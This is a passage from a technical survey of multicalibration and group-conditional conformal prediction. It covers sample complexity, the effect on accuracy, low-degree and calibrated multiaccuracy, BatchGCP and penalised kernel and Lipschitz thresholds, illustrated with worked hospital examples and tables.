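*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies algorithms that can access the groups only through a subroutine that returns the group that best fits a set of weighted cases. For a class of groups with VC dimension $d$, the new algorithm uses about $d/\varepsilon^3$ labelled cases, while earlier algorithms of this kind needed $\varepsilon^{-7}$ or more. Searching the whole class would take only $1/\varepsilon^3+d/\varepsilon^2$ cases. Okoroafor proves that when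 $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$ (and at most polynomial in it), no method can avoid needing the extra cases if it calls the subroutine a reasonable number of times, so limited computing power increases the amount of data required.

Checking a finished predictor can be harder than building one. In each group, the predictions may be too high at some values and too low at others, and both kinds of error count toward the total. With $m$ predicted values, there are $2^m$ patterns of too high and too low, and the worst group depends on the pattern. Okoroafor shows that for some classes, even approximating the multicalibration error of a given predictor is NP-hard, although the subroutine runs quickly. This is a problem for a regulator who has to examine someone else's model. A rougher estimate, within a factor of $\sqrt m$, takes fewer than $4m$ calls to the subroutine. Swap multicalibration,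 a stricter notion that allows a different group at each predicted value, is easy to estimate because each value can be checked separately.

### The effect on accuracy

The true probabilities are multicalibrated on every list of groups, so multicalibration does not conflict with accuracy in principle. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that imposing it on an existing model hardly increases the model's squared error.

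Suppose a hospital already has a model $h$, and adds to its list the sets of patients who receive the same prediction from $h$. Let $f$ be a predictor that is exactly calibrated on these sets. Among patients with $h=v$ and $f=u$, the difference $h-f$ is constant and the average of $f-p^*$ is zero. The product of the two therefore averages zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-p^*)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(h-f)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-p^*)^2\big].$$

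The new predictor's mean squared distance from the truth is lower by exactly the mean squared change in the predictions. If multicalibration moves every prediction by 0.1, this distance falls by 0.01.

With approximate calibration, the improvement can be smaller than this by up to $4\varepsilon+\lambda$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that a multicalibrated predictor can come within $6\varepsilon$ of the best model in any given collection. This bound is loose, since it is 0.06 for $\varepsilon=0.01$, and predicting 1/2 for everybody never has a mean squared distance above 0.25. A hospital can do better by starting the algorithm from its own model, because every correction then brings the predictions closer to the truth and only the final rounding can make them worse. These results are for the population. With limited data, cases reserved for corrections can't be used to train the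 model, so the hospital has to test whether the corrections help more than the extra training data would.

Some other definitions of fairness do conflict with accuracy. Balance requires the average prediction to be the same in every group among people who turn out to have the outcome, and also among those who don't. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so the forecasts could hardly have been better. But they violate balance, because the dry days had a forecast of 80% in the first city and 20% in the second.

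### Between multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Is it possible to keep most of the benefit at a lower price? Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, start from the condition

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{X\in G\}\,w(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $w$ is a weight that depends on the prediction. Multiaccuracy uses only the constant weight 1, and full multicalibration uses an indicator for each bin. In between, degree-$k$ multicalibration uses the powers $1, f, f^2,\dots,f^{k-1}$. There is also a smooth version, which allows every weight that changes gradually with the prediction. It avoids the instability of the expected calibration error, which can jump after a tiny change in the forecasts.

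Degree 2 adds just one condition per group to multiaccuracy: the error must average zero when weighted by the prediction. When this holds exactly, $\mathbb{E}[f\,p^*]=\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ within the group, and expanding the square gives

$$0\le\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f^2\big].$$

The means of $f$ and $p^*$ also agree, so the predictions cannot vary more within the group than the true probabilities do. If everyone in a group has the same true probability, everyone must receive the same prediction. Multicalibration therefore excludes the arbitrary distinctions that multiaccuracy permits, including those at the north clinic. A similar calculation shows that the predictor's squared error is no higher than that of the best function in the class.

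The tolerance needs some care, though. At the north clinic, predictions of 0.4 are too low by 0.1 and predictions of 0.6 are too high by 0.1. The weighted error is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.4\times0.1-0.6\times0.1)=-0.01 ,$$

only a tenth of the actual errors. A tolerance that seems strict could let them through.

Even with a tolerance of zero, degree 2 misses some errors. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 equally often in a group, and the event happens with frequencies 0.35, 0.40 and 0.75. The errors of 0.05, −0.10 and 0.05 add up to zero, both unweighted and weighted by the prediction, so detecting them requires degree 3.

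Low-degree multicalibration saves the most data when there are many possible outcomes. Each prediction is then a list of probabilities, and conditioning on the whole list divides the cases into a huge number of bins. For five outcomes, the sample bound of Gopalan and colleagues grows like $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for low-degree multicalibration, but like $\varepsilon^{-24}$ for getting the same guarantee through full multicalibration. These are only upper bounds, but some of the difference is unavoidable. In *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove that if calibration means conditioning on the full list of probabilities, even distinguishing a perfectly calibrated predictor from a badly calibrated one requires a number of cases exponential in the number of outcomes.

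Another compromise is calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines multiaccuracy on every group with calibration over the whole population. The predictor for the two clinics has this property, so it clearly allows errors within groups. But Casacuberta and colleagues show that it repairs the main weakness of multiaccuracy as a basis for guessing outcomes. Let $c(x)$ be a yes-or-no rule in the class, coded as 1 and −1. Multiaccuracy means that replacing the true probabilities with the predictions does not change the average product with $c$, so

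$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,(2p^*-1)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[c\,(2f-1)\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big|2f-1\big| .$$

The left-hand side is the rule's share of correct guesses minus its share of wrong ones. For a calibrated predictor, the right-hand side is the same difference for guesses made by rounding $f$. Rounding an exactly multiaccurate and calibrated predictor therefore does at least as well as the best rule in the class. With multiaccuracy alone, a rule could be right 75% of the time while the predictions were useless for guessing.

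Calibrated multiaccuracy also takes less computation than multicalibration. If a weak learner returns functions with a correlation of at least 0.1, and the tolerance is also 0.1, the known algorithms call the learner about 100 times for either multiaccuracy or calibrated multiaccuracy, and a million times for multicalibration, ignoring constant factors. Casacuberta and colleagues add that standard regression and calibration software is enough to implement calibrated multiaccuracy.

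The savings in data are more modest, and nobody had shown that there were any until Lu and colleagues did in November 2026. The table below gives their results for calibrated multiaccuracy. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and any separate term for the number of groups, and it uses the common measure of error.

| Guarantee | Order of the sample size | With $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
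| Overall calibration | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| Multiaccuracy | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised predictor | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000,000 |

Randomisation helps because a predictor can round each score up or down at random without changing its average, which preserves multiaccuracy exactly. It has no such advantage for multicalibration. Calibrated multiaccuracy needs fewer cases than multicalibration only until the logarithm of the number of groups reaches about $1/\varepsilon$. At that point, randomised and deterministic predictors both need about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases for either guarantee.

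### One predictor for many decisions

Multicalibration has a further benefit, largely unrelated to fairness, when people use the same forecast for different decisions. One person may take an umbrella at a 10% chance of rain, while the organiser of an outdoor concert cancels only above 50%. Normally, each would do best with a model trained for their own losses. An omnipredictor can serve both because, for every loss in a broad family, a simple rule for acting on its forecasts does nearly as well as the best function in a given class, even one chosen for that loss. Gopalan and colleagues report that multicalibrated predictors have this property for all convex losses that do not change too steeply. In a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, Jessica explains that among cases with the same prediction, no function in the class has any extra power to predict the outcome, which leaves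 a specialised model nothing more to exploit.

This was a strong argument for multicalibration when no less demanding way to achieve omniprediction was known. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) argues that even calibrated multiaccuracy is strictly harder than omniprediction and needs more data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) gives algorithms that need only slightly more data than minimising a single loss. Someone who only wants good decisions under many different losses can therefore aim for omniprediction directly. A hospital that tells patients at the north clinic that their risk is 60% needs more than omniprediction, because the 60% itself has to be accurate for those patients.

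## Prediction sets that are correct over chosen groups

A regression with an indicator for each group gives multiaccurate probabilities, because minimizing the squared loss makes the prediction error average zero in every group. The same kind of regression, fitted to the conformity scores with the pinball loss, gives a threshold for prediction sets that depends on the features. In every chosen group, a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the scores lies at or below this threshold, so the prediction sets have coverage $1-\alpha$ in that group. Jung and colleagues call this property quantile multiaccuracy.

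### Separate calibration and the widest threshold

Older methods calibrate each group separately. When the groups do not overlap, this is called Mondrian conformal prediction, which Gibbs and colleagues trace to a 2003 paper by Vovk and others. Only the thresholds require separate data for each group. As Barber points out in lecture slides, an analyst can still fit a single model to the entire training set.

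If the groups overlap, a patient who belongs to two of them has two thresholds, and the method does not specify which to use. One solution is to calibrate separately for every combination of memberships. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, object that this can split a large group into many small subgroups, each with few calibration cases.

The modified split conformal method of Barber and colleagues avoids the small pieces by giving every patient the highest threshold of any listed group they belong to. Every member of a group then receives at least the group's own threshold, so no group has too little coverage, but many have too much.

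Suppose a hospital lists three groups: everyone, patients with variable blood pressure, and patients with kidney disease. Its patients are split equally among those with neither condition, only the first, only the second, and both. The scores are absolute errors, uniformly distributed between zero and a maximum within each of these four types of patient. The table gives thresholds for a 90% target, with the resulting coverage in brackets.

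| | Neither | Variable only | Kidney only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible score | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| One threshold for everyone | 24 (100%) | 24 (100%) | 24 (100%) | 24 (60%) |
| Widest applicable threshold | 24 (100%) | 32 (100%) | 32 (100%) | 32 (80%) |
| Separate threshold for each kind | 9 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 36 (90%) |

A single threshold gives 90% coverage overall but only 80% among patients with either condition. Using the widest applicable threshold raises coverage in both of those groups to 90%, but overall coverage rises to 95%, and the intervals are on average 48% longer than with a separate threshold for each kind of patient. The excess is greatest for patients with neither condition, whose intervals are more than twice as long as they need to be because the threshold for "everyone" has to allow for the sicker patients.

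Jung and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with ten yes-or-no features. Each value of each feature defined a group, so there were 20 groups and every case belonged to ten of them. Outcomes were noisier for cases with more of the features. The widest-threshold method overcovered in nearly all groups, especially the less noisy ones.

### Why minimising the pinball loss gives the right coverage

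Let the threshold be a linear combination of $d$ chosen functions of the features,

$$q(x)=\beta_1\phi_1(x)+\dots+\beta_d\phi_d(x),$$

and let $\mathcal F$ be the class of all such combinations. If the chosen functions are group indicators, a patient's threshold is the sum of the coefficients of the groups they belong to. The prediction set contains every outcome whose score is no higher than $q(x)$.

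Now choose the $q$ in $\mathcal F$ with the lowest average pinball loss, take any other function $f$ in $\mathcal F$, and change the threshold slightly from $q$ to $q+tf$. For a single case with score $S$, the pinball loss changes at the rate

$$\begin{cases}\alpha f(X) & \text{if } S<q(X),\\ -(1-\alpha) f(X) & \text{if } S>q(X).\end{cases}$$

Both lines equal $f(X)$ times the coverage indicator minus $1-\alpha$, since $1-(1-\alpha)=\alpha$ for a covered case and $0-(1-\alpha)$ is the rate for a miss. If the scores have a continuous distribution at each feature value, exact ties between score and threshold have probability zero, and averaging over all cases gives

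$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb E\big[\ell_\alpha(q(X)+tf(X),S)\big]\Big|_{t=0}=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\big(\mathbf 1\{S\le q(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\big].$$

The function $q+tf$ also belongs to $\mathcal F$, for positive and negative $t$. If this rate were not zero, a small step in one direction or the other would lower the average loss, and $q$ would not be the minimiser. The rate is therefore zero. And since $S\le q(X)$ exactly when the prediction set contains the outcome,

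$$\mathbb E\big[f(X)\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\big]=0\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F .$$

This is the relaxed form of conditional coverage, with $\mathcal F$ as the class of weights. The functions that make up the threshold are also the weights under which coverage is correct, so choosing what the threshold can depend on also determines which groups or shifts the guarantee applies to. If $f$ is the indicator of a group $G$, the equation sets $\mathbb P(X\in G)$ times the group's coverage error to zero, so coverage within $G$ must be exactly $1-\alpha$.

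At the hospital in the table, the minimising threshold is 8 for everyone, plus 12 for variable blood pressure, plus 12 for kidney disease. The four kinds of patient then have these thresholds:

| | Neither | Variable only | Kidney only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted threshold | 8 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Coverage | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Coverage is exactly 90% in all three listed groups, without the excess coverage of the widest-threshold method. It is not 90% for any of the four kinds of patient, because over-coverage and under-coverage can cancel within a group, as errors do for multiaccurate probabilities. Adding "both conditions" to the list would give the threshold a fourth coefficient, and the fitted thresholds for the four kinds of patient would be 9, 18, 18 and 36.

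### One added term per group

Jung and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called BatchGCP, short for "batch group-conditional predictor". It starts from any existing threshold function $q_0$, adds one adjustable number $\lambda_G$ for each group $G$, and minimises the average pinball loss of

$$q_0(x)+\sum_{G\,:\,x\in G}\lambda_G .$$

This is a convex problem with as many unknowns as groups, so standard software can solve it. The result can't have a higher average pinball loss than $q_0$ on the data used for the fit, because setting every $\lambda_G$ to zero gives $q_0$. In the simulation with 20 groups and 15,000 calibration cases, BatchGCP had nearly perfect coverage in every group.

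The derivation above is for the whole population, whereas the algorithm sees only a sample. To bound the difference, Jung and colleagues assume that the scores at each feature value are not too concentrated: an interval of width $w$ may contain at most a probability of $\rho w$, for some constant $\rho$. An analyst can enforce this by adding a little random noise to the scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration cases, the coverage error in every group is then at most of order

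$$\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)+d\log n}{n\,\mathbb P(X\in G)^2}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $d$ is the number of groups.

The fourth root makes this guarantee weak, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. The constants weaken it further. With ten groups, a group that makes up 20% of the population, a million calibration cases and the most favourable values of everything else, the paper's bound still allows an error of about 97 percentage points. BatchGCP worked well in the simulation, so the problem is probably with the proof rather than the method.

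### Undercoverage with many groups

The method has a weakness when the number of coefficients $d$ is not small compared with $n$. The fit makes coverage correct among the calibration cases, but a flexible threshold achieves this partly by adapting to their chance features. A new case does not influence the fit, so the same coverage may not hold for it.

Even a constant threshold has this problem. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the fitted constant is the 90th smallest score, and a new score falls at or below it with probability 90/101, or 89.1%. Split conformal prediction corrects for this by taking the 91st. With several coefficients, there is no such simple rule. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, cites an approximation by Bai and colleagues for normally distributed features, in which the true miss rate is about

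$$\alpha+\frac dn\Big(\frac12-\alpha\Big).$$

At a 90% target, the approximation gives 88% coverage when $d/n=0.05$ and 86% when $d/n=0.1$. Gibbs and colleagues saw notable undercoverage at the same two ratios in a simulation with normally distributed features and groups that depended on whether each feature was positive. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (2025) reports visible bias with 300 cases and 15 or 30 features, and a miss rate more than twice the target with 90 features. For 90 features and a target miss rate of 10%, the approximation gives 22%.

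A simple remedy is to fit the threshold at a stricter level, and Duchi tried two ways of choosing that level. The first solves the formula above for the level that should give a true miss rate of 10%, which is 92.1% when $d/n=0.05$ and 94.4% when $d/n=0.1$. This worked well in simulations. The second multiplies the target coverage by $1+d/n$, which was somewhat too cautious. Neither adjustment has a proof of exact coverage, and the first already requires a level of 100% when $d/n=0.2$.

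### Including the new case in the fit

Gibbs and colleagues remove the bias by letting the new case take part in the fit. Its score is unknown, so they try every possible value:

1. Guess a score $S$ for the new case.
2. Find the threshold function $\hat q_S$ in $\mathcal F$ that minimises the total pinball loss over the $n$ calibration cases and the new case with its guessed score.
3. Admit an outcome $y$ if its score is no higher than $\hat q_S(X_{n+1})$ when $S$ is that same score.

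If $\mathcal F$ contains only constants, this is the pinball version of split conformal prediction. The proof for larger classes needs to consider only one guess, the true score $S_{n+1}$, because coverage depends only on whether the set admits the true outcome. With that guess, the fit uses $n+1$ real cases and treats them all alike. Suppose for the moment that no score lies exactly on the fitted threshold $\hat q$. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero then gives

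$$\frac1{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} f(X_i)\big(\mathbf 1\{S_i\le \hat q(X_i)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)=0\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F .$$

The $n+1$ cases are exchangeable, so every term in this sum has the same expectation. Since the sum is zero, that expectation must be zero. The last term is for the new case, and setting its expectation equal to zero gives the weighted coverage equation.

The fitted threshold actually equals some of the scores, and the pinball loss has no single slope at those points. The procedure counts those cases as covered, so with nonnegative weights the ties can only raise coverage. This gives the first part of the theorem by Gibbs and colleagues. For every nonnegative $f$ in $\mathcal F$ with a positive average, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ in the population that $f$ describes, whatever the distribution of the data. This guarantee also holds for categorical outcomes,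 whose scores are not continuous.

The second part limits the excess. If the scores are continuous given the features, a function with $d$ coefficients can pass through at most $d$ of them, and each tie changes the sum by no more than the largest weight. Therefore, for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$,

$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[f(X_{n+1})\big(\mathbf 1\{Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\big]\Big|\le\frac{d}{n+1}\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{1\le i\le n+1}|f(X_i)|\Big].$$

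For a list of groups, the largest weight is 1, and dividing by the group's share of the population gives

$$1-\alpha\ \le\ \mathbb P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\mid X_{n+1}\in G\big)\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,\mathbb P(X_{n+1}\in G)} .$$

With ten groups, 999 calibration cases and a 90% target, the coverage in a group of 20% of the population is at least 90% and at most

$$0.90+\frac{10}{1000\times0.2}=0.95 .$$

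With 9,999 calibration cases, the upper limit on coverage is 90.5%. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, 999 calibration cases give an upper limit above 100%, so the theorem does not rule out sets that always contain the outcome. The lower limit of 90% applies to groups of any size, but having few cases makes the sets wider.

The weights can be functions other than group indicators. In a simulation with a single feature between 0 and 5, Gibbs and colleagues used a constant and five bell-shaped functions centred at different points. Split conformal prediction gave intervals of constant width with correct coverage only on average. The new method's intervals followed the shape of the data and had correct coverage in the original population and in two populations concentrated around particular feature values. With $n+1$ or more coefficients, however, the threshold could pass through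 every score, including any score guessed for the new point, and the prediction set would contain every outcome. Richer classes of weights therefore need a penalty on complicated thresholds.

### Exact coverage through randomisation

The small excess comes entirely from ties, and a random draw can remove it. Each case in the fit has a multiplier $\eta_i$, a standard quantity in convex optimisation. It is $-\alpha$ if the score is below the fitted threshold, $1-\alpha$ if the score is above it, and somewhere between the two if they are equal. The multipliers balance exactly, even with ties:

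$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\eta_i f(X_i)=0\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F .$$

By exchangeability, $f(X_{n+1})\eta_{n+1}$ then has expectation zero. Gibbs and colleagues draw $U$ uniformly from $[-\alpha, 1-\alpha]$ and include an outcome if its multiplier is below $U$. This interval has length 1, so the true outcome is included with probability $1-\alpha-\eta_{n+1}$. The difference from the target is $-\eta_{n+1}$, which averages to zero when weighted by any $f$ in $\mathcal F$. Coverage is therefore exactly $1-\alpha$ in every group, even if the scores are not continuous.

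In the earlier example with nine calibration patients, whose largest error was 23, a 95% target gave an infinite interval. With randomisation, a new score above 23 has a multiplier of 0.45, because the other nine multipliers are each $-0.05$ and all ten must sum to zero. Half of all draws of $U$ exceed 0.45, so a patient with a predicted blood pressure of 130 gets an interval from 107 to 153 half the time and an infinite one the other half. The true score is among the nine smallest of the ten with probability 90%, and the infinite intervals cover half of the remaining 10%, so coverage is exactly 95%. However, as with randomised risk scores, two identical patients can be treated differently. The version without randomisation is often better if slight overcoverage is acceptable.

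Gibbs and colleagues prove that the new case's multiplier never decreases as the guessed score rises, so it isn't necessary to try every possible score. There is a single cut-off, and the set contains every outcome with a score up to that point. A binary search can find the cut-off with a small number of fits. For classes with a fixed number of coefficients, it is faster to fit one regression to the calibration cases and then trace how the solution changes as the guess increases.

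Prediction is still much slower than with BatchGCP, which only adds up a few coefficients for each new patient. In one of Duchi's simulations, the method of Gibbs and colleagues took about ten times as long to predict as the ordinary regression took to fit and predict. Excluding the time to fit the regression, it took 2,000 to 4,000 times as long. The difference would matter for a website with millions of users, but hardly matters for a hospital with a few hundred patients a day.

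### Coverage on average and after one calibration

The exact guarantee and the one for BatchGCP concern different things, so the exact one may not be as much stronger as it looks. Gibbs and colleagues bound coverage averaged over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. Jung and colleagues bound the coverage from the sample it actually drew, and their bound holds for most samples. This is usually called a training-conditional guarantee.

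Coverage varies around its average from one calibration sample to the next, as it does in split conformal prediction. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that when the scores are continuous and the sample is large, a set calibrated to have the right coverage on average undercovers for about half of all calibration samples.

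Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, give an extreme example of what averaging permits. A procedure ignores the data and, with probability 90%, outputs the set of all possible outcomes, and otherwise outputs the empty set. Averaged over this random choice, it has 90% coverage at every feature value, so it satisfies even full conditional coverage. But it is useless, because any particular set is certain either to contain the outcome or to miss it. A guarantee that held for 95% of calibrations would exclude this procedure, because it has zero coverage in 10% of them.

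Adding a safety margin to the target coverage protects against an unlucky calibration sample. For a single threshold, raising the target by $t$ leaves a chance of at most $e^{-2nt^2}$ that true coverage is below the original target, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, a target of 93.9% gives at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration samples.

The margin must usually be larger if the new population differs from the old one. Pournaderi considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population but 1% of the new one. Its members count about 21 times as much, and a worst-case bound corresponds to a calibration set 21 times smaller. Because the subgroup is only a small part of the new population, Pournaderi's main error term at a 95% target corresponds to a calibration set about 5.2 times smaller.

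The method of Gibbs and colleagues has no general training-conditional guarantee. Duchi explains that methods of this type depend too heavily on individual cases to have one. But in their simulations, Gibbs and colleagues found that the method's coverage stayed close to the target from one calibration sample to the next, and was much more reliable than that of ordinary regression when $d/n$ was large. The two methods differ less when $d/n$ is small. Duchi compared them on five groups and found similar results with 800 calibration cases. With smaller samples, ordinary regression undercovered slightly within the groups, even though its overall coverage was very close to the target.

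### The best achievable rate

Later work improved the training-conditional guarantee considerably. Deng and colleagues reduce the problem to multi-group learning, which seeks one predictor that does nearly as well in each group as the best candidate for that group. They first use part of the data to calibrate a separate prediction set for each group. Then they run a multi-group learning algorithm on fresh data, with these sets as the candidates and a loss of 1 whenever a set misses the outcome. The candidate calibrated for a group has a miss rate of about $\alpha$ there, so the combined predictor's miss rate in that group is at most slightly higher. The additional error is of order

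$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{number of groups}/\delta)}{\text{cases in the group}}},$$

and the result needs no smoothness assumption.

Duchi then proved that ordinary quantile regression, the core of BatchGCP, also has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ without smoothness. With high probability, the miss rate in every group $G$ is at most about

$$\alpha+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\mathbb P(X\in G)}\cdot\frac{d\log n}{n}}$$

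for some constant $c$, plus terms that shrink faster. The factor $\alpha$ under the root means that the error is smaller at high coverage levels. If no two scores are equal, there is a similar limit on overcoverage. The proof shows that, for all possible threshold functions in the class at once, weighted coverage in the sample is close to weighted coverage in the population. It is therefore also close for the function that the regression happens to choose.

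| Method and analysis | The guarantee concerns | Order of the error as $n$ grows | Assumption on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchGCP, Jung and colleagues | Most calibration samples | $n^{-1/4}$ | Smooth |
| Multi-group learning, Deng and colleagues | Most calibration samples | $n^{-1/2}$, undercoverage only | None |
| Quantile regression, Duchi | Most calibration samples | $n^{-1/2}$ | None for undercoverage |
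| New case in the fit, Gibbs and colleagues | The average over samples | No undercoverage, excess of $n^{-1}$ | Continuous for the excess |

The table leaves out logarithms and the dependence on the number of groups.

Could a better method beat $n^{-1/2}$ after a single calibration? Areces and colleagues prove that it could not. For any class of weights that take the values 1 and $-1$ and have VC dimension $d$, and for any way of choosing the threshold function, there is a distribution for which the expected worst weighted coverage error is at least of order

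$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}} .$$

The proof spreads the population over $d$ feature values. Because of the VC dimension, some weight function matches the sign of the coverage error at each value, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel, and the worst weighted error is the average absolute error. Keeping this error small requires good estimates of $d$ separate quantiles, each from about $n/d$ cases. A smoothness assumption would not help, because the distributions in the proof already have smooth, nearly flat densities. A more flexible kind of set, with both a lower and an upper limit on the score, would improve the bound by at most a constant factor. The bound is consistent with the $1/n$ rate for the method of Gibbs and colleagues, because that rate is for an average over calibrations, in which random errors largely cancel.

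The $d$ in this bound depends on what the guarantee has to include. A list of 1,000 groups has a VC dimension of at most 9, because picking out every subset of ten points would take 1,024 groups, but the linear combinations of their indicators can have dimension 1,000. Correct coverage in each listed group can therefore require far less data than correct coverage under every weighting built from them. The multi-group approach uses this difference, and its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But its loss counts how often the sets miss and does not depend on their size, so the guarantee allows sets that are wider than necessary.

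## Prediction sets for very large classes of weights

A doctor may want correct coverage among patients close to any given age, body weight and blood pressure. Each combination of these values is the centre of its own kernel weight, so the class contains infinitely many functions. The exact method of Gibbs and colleagues then returns a prediction set containing every possible outcome, because such a flexible threshold can pass through any guessed score.

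### A penalty on complicated thresholds

Gibbs and colleagues repair this by adding a penalty $R(q)$, which is larger for more complicated threshold functions. For each guessed score, the threshold $q$ now minimises

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\ell_\alpha\big(q(X_i),S_i\big)+R(q),$$

and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The penalty causes some coverage error, but one can work out how much. At the minimum, a small step from $\hat q$ to $\hat q+tf$ must leave the total unchanged to first order, so the slope of the loss and the slope of the penalty cancel. The slope of the loss is the weighted coverage error, as in the fit without a penalty. Therefore

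$$\mathbb E\big[f(X_{n+1})\big(\mathbf 1\{Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\big]=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{d}{dt}R(\hat q+tf)\Big|_{t=0}\Big]+\text{interpolation term}.$$

The interpolation term comes from scores that lie exactly on the threshold. With nonnegative weights it can only raise coverage, and randomising the sets removes it.

Suppose the hospital's threshold is a constant plus an extra amount $\beta$ for patients with variable blood pressure, and the penalty is $0.001\,\beta^2$. If the fitted $\beta$ is 8, the penalty's slope in $\beta$ is $2\times0.001\times8=0.016$. Variable patients make up 20% of the total, so their coverage is $0.016/0.2$, or 8 percentage points, below the target of 90%. The penalty does not apply to the constant, so marginal coverage is still 90%, and stable patients have 92%. The fit raises the threshold for variable patients, but by too little, and the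 shortfall in their coverage can be calculated from $\beta$.

### Kernel functions

A Gaussian kernel is a bump of weight around one chosen case. Sums of many such bumps, positive and negative and centred at different points, form a very flexible class of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each function $g$ in it has a norm $\|g\|$, which is large if $g$ is tall or jagged.

Gibbs and colleagues let the threshold be the sum of a linear part with $d$ coefficients and a kernel part $q_K$, and penalise only the kernel part, by $\lambda\|q_K\|^2$. A weight function $f$ likewise has a linear part and a kernel part $f_K$. If $f$ is nonnegative, coverage in the population it describes is

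$$1-\alpha-\frac{2\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\langle \hat q_K,f_K\rangle}{\mathbb E[f(X)]},$$

apart from the interpolation term. The inner product $\langle \hat q_K,f_K\rangle$ measures how closely the two functions rise and fall together. It is zero for weights that belong entirely to the linear part, so coverage under those is almost exact. A hospital should therefore put the groups and shifts it cares about most into the linear part, although not indiscriminately. In a simulation with features unrelated to the outcome, adding them to the linear part made the sets longer.

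For a single bump $f_z$ centred at $z$, the inner product is simply the height of the fitted kernel part at $z$. Coverage near $z$ is then about

$$1-\alpha-\frac{2\lambda\,\hat q_K(z)}{\mathbb E[f_z(X)]}.$$

If $\lambda=0.01$, the kernel part raises the threshold by 2 units at $z$, and the average weight is 0.4, coverage is 10 percentage points too low. Coverage is too high where the kernel part lowers the threshold. A shift of the same size causes a larger error where patients are rare or the kernel is narrow, because the average weight is smaller. As the kernel shrinks to a point, the average weight tends to zero and the formula no longer ensures that coverage is near the target, as expected from the impossibility theorem.

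A user can estimate this error from an ordinary fit to the calibration cases. Gibbs and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the estimate is accurate to order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ simultaneously for all weight functions of limited size whose average is not too close to zero. The hospital can therefore choose a neighbourhood after seeing the fit and report the coverage to expect there, even if it is not 90%.

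Making $\lambda$ smaller reduces the error from the penalty but leaves more scores exactly on the threshold. The interpolation term is at most of order $d\log n/(\lambda n)$, multiplied by the ratio of the largest weight to the average one. In an experiment with 650 calibration cases, $d=5$ and $\lambda$ near 1, this term was about 0.005. If $\lambda$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, both sources of error are of order $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Shen and Yu prove a bound of this order for kernel functions of limited norm, without a linear part, when the scores have a bounded density.

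### Lipschitz functions

A function is Lipschitz if it changes at a limited rate. Its Lipschitz constant, $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, is the largest change in $f$ per unit of distance between two cases. With the penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{Lip}(q)$, adding $tf$ to the threshold can raise the penalty by at most $\lambda t\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. Coverage under a nonnegative weight $f$ is therefore within

$$\frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)}{\mathbb E[f(X)]}$$

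of the target, again apart from the interpolation term.

A weight that is 0 up to age 60, rises steadily to 1 at age 70 and stays there has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 per year. If its average is 0.2 and $\lambda=0.1$, coverage is within 5 percentage points of the target. With the same average, a weight that made this rise in five years would have coverage within 10 points. A constant weight has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the penalty adds no error to marginal coverage.

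This is easier to interpret than the kernel result, but the bound on the interpolation term shrinks slowly as $n$ grows. Ignoring logarithms, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$ with one or two features and $n^{-1/(2p)}$ with $p>2$ features. With ten features, halving the bound would take about a million times as much data. Gibbs and colleagues doubt that their bound is tight, but they warn that the sets can be very conservative with more than a few features, and they use kernels for their own data.

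### Crime rates and cell images

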